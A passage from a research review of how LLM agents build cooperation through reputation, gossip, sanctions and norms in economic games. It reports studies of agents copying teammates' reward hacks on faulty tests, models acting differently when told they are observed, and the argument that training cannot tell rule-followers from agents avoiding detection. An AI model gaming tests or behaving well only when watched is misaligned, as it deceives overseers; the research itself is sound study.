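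| Contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The best results came from rules under which a model hardly needs to predict anyone's reaction. Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma makes anyone who defects give the other player 2 points. A player then gets 1 point for defecting and 2 for cooperating, whatever the other player does, so cooperating is always better. A mediator can offer similar protection by cooperating if both players delegate to it and defecting if only one does. But these agreements need an enforcer, and strangers often don't have one.

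Public records need no enforcer, and in theory they could have supported full cooperation at these settings. But they helped much less than playing repeatedly with the same partner, and they hardly helped in the traveller's dilemma.

Some models also did well in ways that left others worse off. In the common pot game with extended records, Qwen averaged 1.15 points a round. The reasoning version of Gemini averaged 0.95, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had ever contributed. All the models except the two Gemini versions withheld their contribution in at least half of first rounds, so Gemini probably lost points by contributing at the start.

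### Why more information seemed to hurt

The overall score fell from 0.32 to 0.23 with the extended record, although this record should have made cooperation easier by showing whether a partner who defected was punishing a cheat. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble with the extra information or with its format in the prompt, a tree of games with each earlier partner's history nested under the round in which that partner appeared. They also point out that people often judge one another by simple first-order rules.

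Most of the fall comes from the trust game. The combined payoff there depends only on whether the investor hands over the money, since sharing just divides the total. The drop from 0.67 to 0.43 therefore means investors with more information trusted less often.

The prisoner's dilemma experiments covered five combinations of record length and continuation probability. The extended record did worse than the simple record in three of them and better in two, which is weak evidence that the extended record does harm in that game.

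The second puzzle, mentioned earlier, is that cooperation rose when further rounds became less likely. With the simple record, the models in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated 54% of the time when the chance of another round was 70%, 41% at 80%, and 32% at 90%. With the extended record, the figures were 47%, 36% and 41%, which show no steady trend.

The scoring method may explain part of this. Although the prompts described a random ending, the researchers ran 15 rounds each time and weighted each round by the chance that the game would have lasted that long. The first three rounds therefore carry 66% of the weight when the chance of another round is 70%, but only 34% when it is 90%. If the models cooperated 60% of the time in the first three rounds and 20% afterwards, the same behavior would score 0.46 with a 70% chance of another round and 0.34 with a 90% chance.

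The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. The same decline over time could explain this third puzzle, because partners without a history appear only in the first round. By the time a model meets a partner with a good record, it has usually met some defectors too. Introducing a newcomer in round ten would test whether the models prefer strangers to proven cooperators.

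The models did react to bad records. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round.

### The reasons the models gave

In the analysis described earlier, the models' written reasons also differed between the versions. When partners changed, the models cited uncertainty about the other players in 58% of decisions, more often than under any other rules. They frequently mentioned trust and attempts to influence others' later behavior, both with changing partners and with a fixed one. These considerations were rare when the models had a mediator or a contract.

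Reciprocity, which the researchers defined as responding to another player's actions in kind, occasionally came up in the reasoning when the partner was fixed, mostly for Gemini and Claude. It did not come up when partners changed. Conforming to a social norm was almost never a reason under any rules.

The models considered later reactions, but they seem to have used a partner's record mainly to predict its next move. In a prisoner's dilemma, that prediction gives them no reason to cooperate. A model that is unsure how later partners will interpret its own record may also not expect them to reward cooperation.

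### Gossip among strangers

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* reports far more cooperation among strangers. In its system, ALIGN, the recipient in a donation game posts a public message about what the donor did, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. Later donors read these messages before they decide. ALIGN also prompts each agent to reflect on how to serve its own long-term interest.

Without gossip, nobody who could reward a donor learns of the gift, so a self-interested donor should never give. With gossip and no known final round, giving can benefit the donor if the discount factor exceeds c/b, the ratio of what the donor gives up to what the recipient gains. The table shows how often donors gave in the game with no known final round, where the discount factor was 0.99.

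| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

The paper classes the first four as chat models and the other four as reasoning models, although two of the reasoning models are "Instruct" versions. With gossip, the two groups gave about equally often, 87% and 85% on average. They differed when giving was a mistake for a self-interested agent. Without gossip, two of the chat models still gave sometimes, while the reasoning models never did. When the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, but some chat models gave often.

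The paper concludes that reasoning models follow incentives and that chat models can cooperate more than is in their interest. In support of the first claim, agents gave more when the discount factor put more weight on future payoffs, and the effect was strongest in reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues found no such response when they changed the chance of another round.

The agents' reflections fit this explanation too. DeepSeek with reasoning wrote that giving would build a good reputation and bring help from others later. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which gave less often, wrote mostly about the immediate loss and the fact that this recipient could never repay it.

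Gossip also gives agents a chance to lie. The recipient writes the report, so when a donor rightly refuses a cheat, the cheat gets to describe the refusal. A harder test included two attackers who never gave, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers because they compared the messages with their own experience.

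When the researchers replaced gossip messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they had told the agents which number meant a good report. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

### Agents that choose their partners

An agent that can choose its partners can also use reputation to avoid anyone who behaved badly. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a system called RepuNet around this option in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). Twenty agents ran on GPT-4o mini, some prompted to care about the group and others about their own gain.

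After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, with a score between −1 and 1. It also writes an assessment of itself, based on how it thinks others see it. It then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact and whether to gossip. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments in which the recipient could break its promise to share the returns. The table shows cooperation at the end.

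| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| No reputation assessments | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little in RepuNet but accounted for almost all of the improvement in ALIGN, probably because RepuNet's agents can meet the same partner again and remember how it behaved. In ALIGN no pair meets twice, so an agent can learn almost nothing about its next partner from its own experience. RepuNet's gossip was also a poor source of warnings, since about 90% of it was positive in the energy-saving scenario.

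The experiment doesn't show why the assessments mattered so much. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off defectors, so defecting put an agent at a disadvantage. But the system also made every agent regularly describe its own standing, which may have reminded it to behave well. Ren and colleagues removed both kinds of assessment at once, so either effect could explain the drop.

### Why some groups cooperate and others don't

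An older experiment also found large differences between models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donation game over several generations. The agents with the most resources survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* points out that this game had a known end, so purely selfish agents had no reason to give. The generosity must have had another source, such as habit or a norm of fairness.

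The four designs differ in several ways that could affect cooperation.

| | Who played | What a player knew about its partner | Could it avoid a partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Six different models | A record of moves in the last three rounds | No |
| ALIGN | Copies of one model | Public messages from earlier recipients | No |
| RepuNet | Copies of one model, some told to be prosocial | Its own assessments, plus gossip | Yes |
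| Vallinder and Hughes | Copies of one model | The partner's last move, and those of earlier partners | No |

The records were accurate and everyone could see the relevant part, so a lack of information can't explain the poor results with them. But the models had to work out for themselves what a record meant, and one might treat a refusal as cheating while another treated it as deserved punishment. When observers disagree like this, a donor cannot know which action will protect its reputation. A message that criticises somebody for being selfish contains a judgement as well as a fact, which makes it easier for readers to agree. The test with ones and zeros supports this explanation, since cooperation collapsed when the agents lacked a shared meaning for the signals.

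Copies of one model also have an advantage because they are likely to read the same message in the same way. In a mixed population, a few habitual defectors can spoil many records, a possibility Tewolde and colleagues mention. Nobody has yet separated these two explanations. Doing so would require running ALIGN's gossip in a mixed population and giving copies of one model only a record of moves.

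ALIGN's prompts also told agents to maximise long-term gain, and some explained the game's equilibria. Removing that explanation, or the memory of earlier reflections, hurt only some of the weaker models, so these aids seem less important than the gossip.

### Reading a record and protecting one's own

With gossip switched on, donors learn how recipients behaved in the past, and they also know that others will hear about their own choice. Either change could lead them to give more.

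Jung and colleagues measured the two effects separately in the single-round experiment described earlier. They call the first the reputation gradient:

G = P(cooperate | partner's score is +3 to +5) − P(cooperate | partner's score is −5 to −3)

The score is the number of times the partner recently cooperated minus the number of times it defected. The second measure, image concern, is the corresponding difference between public and anonymous choices. The gradient was much larger than image concern in both groups of models, and the reasoning models scored higher on both measures.

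A model that only maximized its points in that round would have a gradient of zero, since defecting earns more points against every partner. The positive gradients suggest that the models follow something like a rule of treating good partners well. They could also have wrongly treated the partner's likely cooperation as a reason to cooperate.

Jung and colleagues report these measures only as group averages, which may hide large differences between models. In their repeated games, the gap between cooperation with generous partners and cooperation with extortionate ones was 53 points for Qwen3-8B, 33 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and only 2 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, though all three are reasoning models.

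When their choices were anonymous, reasoning models sometimes defected more against a partner with the best possible score of +5 than against one with +4. This could mean that they exploit the most trusting partners when they have no reputation to lose. Making choices public had an inconsistent effect on instruction-tuned models, which cooperated more in private at some scores.

The wording of the test makes image concern hard to interpret. In the public version, the prompt included a rule that cooperating would add a point to the model's reputation and defecting would subtract one, which also indicated which choice counted as good. A model might cooperate to gain the point, to be rewarded by later partners, or because it takes the rule as a hint about what to do.

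ALIGN's results with different discount factors are better evidence that some models protect their reputations. Raising the discount factor increases the value of help the donor may receive later without changing what the donor knows about the recipient, and reasoning models responded by giving more. They also mostly stopped giving when the game had a known end. Both results fit agents that give because they expect something in return, although a model could also have learned from textbooks that cooperation suits long games.

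### When a model is told it is being watched

People often behave differently when someone is watching, even if the observer will never deal with them again. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) looked for a similar effect in how GPT-5.2 writes. They ran 100 debates on whether AI is conscious, each with four agents and ten rounds, and varied only the description of who was watching.

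They measured vocabulary variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. The table shows how much this ratio rose from the first round to the last.

| What the agents were told | Rise in word variety | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing and evaluating them | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| Unnamed observers are evaluating them | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
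| An automated AI auditor is evaluating them | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody is observing them | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
| Researchers are their audience but are not monitoring them | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

After correction for multiple comparisons, word variety differed significantly only between the first and last rows, so the order of the rows may not be meaningful. The difference between being observed by researchers and being unobserved was not significant. Messages to an audience were clearly longer, though only by about 3%.

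A repeat of the experiment gives another reason for caution. In three of the four repeated conditions, the averages matched the original ones to a tenth of a percentage point. Individual debates varied so much that two independent runs would normally differ by one or two points.

Even a solid difference would be weak evidence about reputation. The observers in this experiment had no later dealings with the agents, so they couldn't reward or punish them. The prompt also told the observed agents that they were in a behavioural experiment and that researchers would evaluate their "ethical alignment". Agents would naturally respond to that description with a more formal style, because exam answers and formal reports in the training data are probably written that way. The results therefore fit the explanation that the agents recognised a test better than the explanation that they cared about their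 reputation.

The two explanations predict different behaviour in a game with real stakes. An agent that cares about its reputation should behave better when future partners are watching than when outside researchers are, because only the partners can respond. An agent that recognises a test should react at least as strongly to the researchers as to the partners. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo varied who the observer was, but not whether the observer could act on what it saw.

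### How models judge other agents

Reputation also depends on which agents are judging. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve or disapprove of a player's action in a three-player game with a common pot. They told the models the player's reputation, the other two players' reputations, and which action the player chose. The two actions had the neutral labels X and Y, and the models judged each case 50 times.

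Given only this basic description, both models approved of almost every contribution and disapproved of almost every refusal, whoever the other players were. This closely resembles image scoring, the first-order rule that ignores whom a donor helped or refused.

The researchers then tried two prompts with more background. In one, they summarised what the leading eight rules have in common. In the other, they told the models that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders, and that refusing to cooperate could be acceptable. With either prompt, the models approved less often of helping bad players and more often of refusing them, especially when both of the other players were bad.

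When only one of the other players was bad, the models still usually disapproved of a good player who refused to contribute. Stable cooperation in groups of three requires them to approve of this refusal, under the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". Wei and colleagues conclude that these models are too forgiving to be reliable judges of reputation. The models' judgements, like image scoring, would discourage honest agents from punishing cheats.

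The same habit could explain why extended records did so little in the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues. Their models defected against most partners who had just defected, although the extended record could show that some of those partners had been punishing a cheat. That information helps only if the model reading it accepts punishment as an excuse. The two studies used different models, so the connection is still a guess. Researchers could test it by writing a rule such as simple standing into the prompt, so that every player judges the same record in the same way. Tewolde and colleagues leave reputation systems with built-in norms to future work.

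## Experiments on norms

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of almost every contribution to a common pot. They may have been applying a simple norm that people should contribute, or they may have tried to predict the effects of their approval. The same uncertainty applies to an agent's own conduct, because researchers disagree about what an agent is doing when it follows a norm.

### Calculation or appropriateness

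On one account, a norm is a summary of how other people react. An agent that always pays for what it takes doesn't have to work out, for every invoice, who might hear about a missed payment and what they would do. An agent that maximises its long-term gains follows the norm because the full calculation would nearly always lead to the same choice.

The AI safety researcher Christiano (2016) gives the strongest version of this view in *Integrity for consequentialists*. He picks actions by their consequences, but pretends that picking an action makes everyone know he is the kind of person who picks it. Even with the coffee already in the shop, a buyer that reasoned this way would consider what would have happened if the supplier had known it wouldn't pay. She would never have delivered, and the shop would have lost both the coffee and her future trade.

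The pretence looks odd, since the supplier can't know today what the buyer will decide tomorrow. But her expectations come from somewhere: past dealings with this buyer and others like it, its reputation, her reasoning about how such buyers decide, and any signs that give it away. Christiano argues that each of these gives the buyer some reason to behave well, and that together they come to roughly the same thing as pretending that she knows. (Some of the reasons count only under a decision theory in which an agent chooses as if it had not yet learned how others acted. Christiano accepts such a theory and allows that readers may not.)

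He also argues that a low chance of detection matters less than it seems. Suppose Alice catches Bob's bad behaviour half the time in one situation and 5% of the time in another. To deter him equally in the second, she needs a penalty ten times as large. A $200 penalty at 50% and a $2,000 penalty at 5% both cost Bob $100 on average. Alice also has less experience of the second situation, so each case she catches affects her opinion of Bob more. By this argument, the reason to behave well stays about as strong as detection becomes rarer, and vanishes only when nobody could ever see, infer or predict what an agent does.

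That works only while penalties can keep growing. A shop can't lose more than its suppliers' trade is worth, so it gains by not paying them if the chance of detection is low enough. The argument also weakens when the agent is powerful, and pretending that everyone knows about the cheating doesn't help. If the shop is the only buyer for miles, the supplier may have to keep selling to it even though she knows it cheats.

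One reader of *Integrity for consequentialists* objected that an ideal agent would just calculate the effects on its reputation. On this view, people need rules of thumb about integrity because they calculate badly and can't deceive perfectly. Both reasons would apply less to software agents as they became more capable. Christiano doesn't rely on calculation alone. In the post he mentions caring about the people around him, and six years later he wrote that he no longer considered consequences the most important justification for the principle.

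*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that people act by completing patterns, much as language models do. An agent has no score to maximise. It asks what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person does in such a situation. For example, a buyer for a respectable shop pays because that is what such buyers do.

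Others' reactions still matter on this account, but mainly as information. Leibo and colleagues define a sanction as any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval, and a norm as behaviour that a whole community conventionally encourages in this way. Let m be what an agent remembers, and m′ the same memory with somebody's disapproval of action a added. In simplified form, the agent is sensitive to that sanction if

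p(a | m′) < p(a | m)

so that remembering the disapproval makes the action less likely. The agent need not have suffered the disapproval itself. It is enough to hear that people were disgusted by a shop that cheated its supplier.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which of the two accounts is right. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, and point out that a good enough pattern-completer, told to maximise r, will choose whatever maximises r. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) go further and treat comparing expected values as a practice that agents learn to use where it is appropriate. They prefer their theory because they consider it simpler. A theory this flexible is hard to refute, but experiments can still test which method an agent uses to decide in a particular situation.

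The best test is again a case where sanctions disappear, for instance because suppliers have stopped checking their invoices and no longer talk to one another. A plain far-sighted maximiser would then stop paying, while Christiano's agent would continue. An agent that acts on what seems appropriate should also keep paying for a while, because it remembers buyers paying, but should start missing payments when it sees other shops cheat without anyone objecting. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that established norms tend to last because every act of disapproval reinforces them, and that reinforcement would be missing here.

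Developers can't easily choose between an agent that always follows a rule and one that follows it only when doing so benefits it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that the two behave the same wherever somebody would notice a deviation, so training that rewards good conduct can't separate them. Showing a model examples of good conduct doesn't solve this, because the examples don't cover situations where nobody would notice.

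### Rules learned from punishment

In earlier simulations, agents knew nothing about norms and had to learn them from being punished. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster et al., 2022) trained agents to gather berries, including one poisonous kind. The poison took effect after a delay, so the agents had trouble linking the harm to the berry. They learned to avoid it better when it was taboo, meaning other agents punished anyone who ate it.

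The researchers then added a taboo on eating a harmless berry, and the agents did even better. The extra rule led to more violations, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Agents learned to obey the rules after others had learned to enforce them.

These agents avoided the harmless berry only because they were punished for eating it. If the punishment stopped, they would keep avoiding the berry until they happened to eat one and training adjusted their behavior. A reward-seeking learner can therefore keep following a norm out of habit after the punishment ends, so this persistence does not prove that an agent considers what is appropriate.

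Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) gave their agents a component that learned from public punishments to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. They also built in a motive to punish whatever the group punished, so the agents didn't have to discover why enforcement was worthwhile. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises a related problem with simulations of language models, which is that the experimenter sets the payoffs and the norms that emerge largely follow from them.

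Different models use punishment differently under the same payoffs. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes let agents in their donation game spend resources to punish others. Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher than they did without the option, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

Sanctions can support a rule whether or not it is good. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) notes that the sanctions that sustain human cooperation also enforce food taboos, clothing customs and, sometimes, harmful practices.

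### Favouring one's own group

Language models learn about norms from their training text, so experiments can test how much they also learn from the agents around them. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) ran about 4,400 small societies of agents on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the main experiments, each society had eight agents, split into two groups with meaningless names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent kept a log of what it gave and received, and of who belonged to which group.

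Each agent then made several one-off decisions, with no memory of the previous ones. Chen measured favouritism as the points the agent gave to the member of its own group minus the points it gave to the outsider.

The results depended heavily on whether the agent could keep points for itself. When it had to give all ten away, GPT-4.1 mini favoured its own group by about 6 points based on the label alone, and ten rounds of history added almost nothing. When it could keep points, the effect of the label fell to under 2 points and history added nearly 4. Most of the other models changed in the same direction. Chen suggests that models act out their group membership when they choose between two groups and have nothing to lose by giving. Once GPT-4.1 mini could keep points, it stopped giving everything to one group.

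When there was a cost, history increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models. It also affected how agents treated strangers who had a group label but had not taken part in the earlier rounds.

Chen replaced the real rounds with scripted ones to find out what the agents were learning from history. The table shows favouritism for six of the models. In the scripted rounds for the last column, members of both groups usually favoured their own group, but the insider in question had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous.

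| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 0.5 | −5.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

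Favouritism nearly disappeared when everyone had split evenly, and it reversed in every model when the agent had watched its own group favour the other group. When an individual's record conflicted with the group pattern, eleven OpenAI models relied on the record and the four smallest relied on the group pattern. Chen hid the group labels in these tests. Showing them moved GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 back towards favouring a member of their own group.

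GPT-6 Astra's behaviour shows how a norm can sustain itself. Its agents opened each real game with an even split, so they only ever saw even splits, and they kept dividing the points evenly in almost every round. Astra was not simply following a principle of fairness, because it showed strong favouritism after reading a scripted history of favouritism, and nearly as much when the script covered only what others had done. Claude Opus 5.5 copied more selectively. It matched its group's generosity to outsiders but mostly declined to favour its own side, even when everyone else did.

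An agent that maximised its own points and expected no reaction to these one-off decisions would have kept all ten. Apart from Astra and the smallest model, the OpenAI models kept fewer than three on average once there was a history of giving. This fits copying better than calculation, but it doesn't rule calculation out. An agent that assumed the society would continue might have given points to earn goodwill, and a group's past generosity is a fair guide to who will return a gift. A clearer test would be to tell some agents that nobody would ever see or respond to what they gave.

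Chen also tested how agents respond to disapproval. In one scripted continuation, two members of an agent's own group mistreated the agent for five rounds while the rest went along. Afterwards, the offenders apologised, or they returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. GPT-5.6 Terra's later favouritism towards its group was 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand, compared with 2.3 if nobody did anything. With the stronger models, the victim still gave the offenders almost nothing.

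In another continuation, a group member cheated in a tournament, and agents could give up a point to disavow the cheat. With most models, nearly all agents did. But when the rest of the group excused the cheat, the share that did so fell to 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for the reasoning model o3. These agents seem to have learned from the group's reaction whether the act deserved a sanction, much as Leibo and colleagues would expect.

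Chen predicted that agents would be more generous to other members after a winner shared the prize with the group, but they were not. Chen concludes that a single act changes one agent's reputation, while agents infer a norm only from repeated behaviour. Rewriting the prompt in plainer prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, but the nine stronger models showed the effect with every wording.

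### Copying a teammate's cheat

Chen's instructions didn't tell agents not to favour their group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents also copy something their instructions forbid. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it and agents could pass only by cheating. The instructions banned writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

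The seventeen experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven percent of Luna agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could also read a record of code their teammates had submitted, usually labelled accepted or rejected. The table compares the share of Luna agents that cheated with and without various changes. The starting figures differ because the changes were tested in separate experiments.

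| Change | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows an accepted cheat instead of only honest work | 4% | 94% |
| Instructions say that code passing the visible tests is accepted (empty record) | 6% | 44% |
| An audit reverses the acceptance and penalises the teammate | 96% | 68% |
| An honest teammate posts a warning in the chat (cheat unlabelled) | 64% | 21% |
| Two teammates post warnings (cheat unlabelled) | 76% | 3% |

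Two thirds of the agents copied a cheat that had led to a penalty for their teammate, though they should have avoided it if they expected the same treatment. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Acceptance led to much more copying than rejection, so expecting disapproval had some effect, but it was often too weak to stop an agent.

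Vaid recorded whether the agents cheated but not what they expected to happen, so this doesn't show that they were unable to foresee disapproval. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowing a norm from anticipating who will enforce it and how, and an agent could fail at either. An agent could also expect a penalty and not be deterred. Each session was short, so a penalty would have had little effect on the agent, whereas a shop would have to keep dealing with the suppliers it had angered.

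Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The label may have led agents to think that the team tolerated the cheat. Many agents said they copied it because it had been accepted, and labels changed behaviour even when the code stayed the same. The record may also have shown agents how to cheat, since it included working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. In support of this, showing lone agents an unattributed cheat raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and saying that it came from an accepted teammate made no difference. Each explanation seems to account for part of the effect.

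A teammate's warning was the closest these experiments came to peer disapproval. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had marked as accepted, so apparent approval by the system outweighed one teammate's objection. The warning may also have worked partly because it pointed out that the test was faulty. A neutral note saying the same thing, with no teammate objecting, reduced copying by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%, but had much less effect on Luna.

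Cheating spread in larger groups as well. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the habit lasted only while the earlier cheating remained in the agent's context. Within the same conversation, agents cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if they had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

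Claude Opus 5.5 again behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which the record contained an accepted cheat. It evidently understood the situation and did not copy the cheat. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Resistance to a bad example may therefore depend on the model version and the task as well as the company that trained the model.

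### "What if everybody did that?"

An agent can also reject an action without expecting anyone to object to it or copy it. People often do this by asking what would happen if everybody took that action, a method psychologists call universalisation.

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied cases in which an action is harmful only if too many people do it. In one case, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook, and the researchers told participants that the others who were interested would not use it. John's choice would therefore harm nobody, and he has no reason to fear that others will follow.

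The model that Levine and colleagues propose compares two imagined worlds. Let U(n) be how well things go overall if n people act, and N the number who would act if they felt free to. The probability that somebody judges the action acceptable is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(τ · [U(0) − U(N)] + β))

where τ sets how strongly the difference between the worlds affects the judgement, and β sets which way people lean when there is no difference. If the lake can bear seven hooks and three people want one, all three may use it. If ten want one, it is wrong for any of them, even if nobody else goes ahead. The question is what would happen if everyone felt free to act, not if everyone acted. Otherwise it would be wrong to become a dentist.

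Participants accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a good explanation of why actions of this type were wrong in 77% of their responses. They accepted harm to someone as a good explanation in only 20%. *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed that people also use this reasoning to decide when breaking a rule is acceptable, and tested the idea with simulated agents leaving a queue for water.

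For an AI agent, an imagined world where everyone acts as it does can be close to the real one. If a thousand shops use copies of one model, a copy that finds a good reason not to pay can expect many of the others to find it too. Christiano makes a version of this argument about people, whose decisions are more closely correlated the more alike they are.

Researchers have tested universalisation on language models in GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) by Piatti and colleagues. Five copies of a model share a resource, such as a stock of fish, and decide each month how much to take. They can also talk to one another, which proved important for sustaining the resource. Most models exhausted it, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better with a prompt based on universalisation.

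That prompt also gave the agents the amount everyone could take before the resource would shrink, so they didn't have to calculate it (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents can then take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 12, only 40 tonnes remain, the stock recovers to 80, and the safe catch falls to 8 tonnes each. An agent that can't work out the limit may deplete the stock without being greedy.

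A second replication supports this reading. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tested universalisation prompts at different levels of abstraction. Older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. The older models may have had more trouble calculating the limits than applying the moral principle.

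Reasoning models also outperformed general-purpose models of similar size in the replication. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) found the opposite in a game where agents contributed to a common pot and could join an institution that let them pay to enforce contributions. Better foresight favours restraint in the fishing game, because an agent that exhausts the fish loses its own future catch, but in the common pot game an agent can gain by letting others contribute and pay for enforcement.

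Some agents restrain themselves even when the actual incentives give them no reason to. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports on Claude agents that drew supplies from a store described to them as shared and at risk of running out. In the program, the store always refilled, and an agent's survival depended only on how much it took. The agents still took very little, and some went insolvent. They acted on the description rather than the payoffs, as an agent would if it did what seemed appropriate. But an agent that believed the description had some reason to hold back, and the paper calls the result suggestive rather than a test.

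Universalisation also depends on agents reaching the same verdict about the same case. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable models' moral verdicts are in 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas. The four models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, changed their verdicts in 13% to 22% of cases when the arguments for and against came in a different order. Spreading the arguments over several messages instead of one changed 10% to 24% of verdicts. Two copies of a model that receive the same facts in a different order may therefore disagree about whether to use the hook, so neither can safely assume that the other will make the same choice.

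## Tests of whether models predict others and act on it

Two agents that can't count on making the same choice have to predict each other's choices. This requires theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else knows, believes and wants, and to work out from that what they will do. An agent can have this ability without using it. Suppose the coffee supplier hasn't noticed that the shop owes her money. The shop's agent may answer correctly when an experimenter asks whether she knows about the debt, but that doesn't show whether it takes her ignorance into account when it decides whether to pay, and most tests have not measured this.

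### The marble in the basket

Psychologists test young children with the false-belief task. In one version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved. Children who can't yet separate Sally's beliefs from their own say the box.

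*ToMBench* (2024) recounts the early results with language models. In 2023, Michal Kosinski and, separately, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on false-belief tasks, which suggested that the models might have developed theory of mind without being trained for it. Tomer Ullman then showed that trivial changes to the stories, such as making the container transparent, could make models fail. Critics suspected that the models were picking up on familiar patterns in the stories, a Clever Hans effect.

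A model can also do well on such tests without visibly tracking anyone's beliefs. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) describes training small models on several benchmarks, which are collections of questions like *ToMBench*. Models with up to 3 billion parameters reached high accuracy while their written reasoning became much shorter and less meaningful.

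### Predicting Rock and not playing Paper

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, object to the tests for a different reason. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. People who can predict somebody usually act on the prediction, so psychologists can test for literal theory of mind and assume functional theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this about language models.

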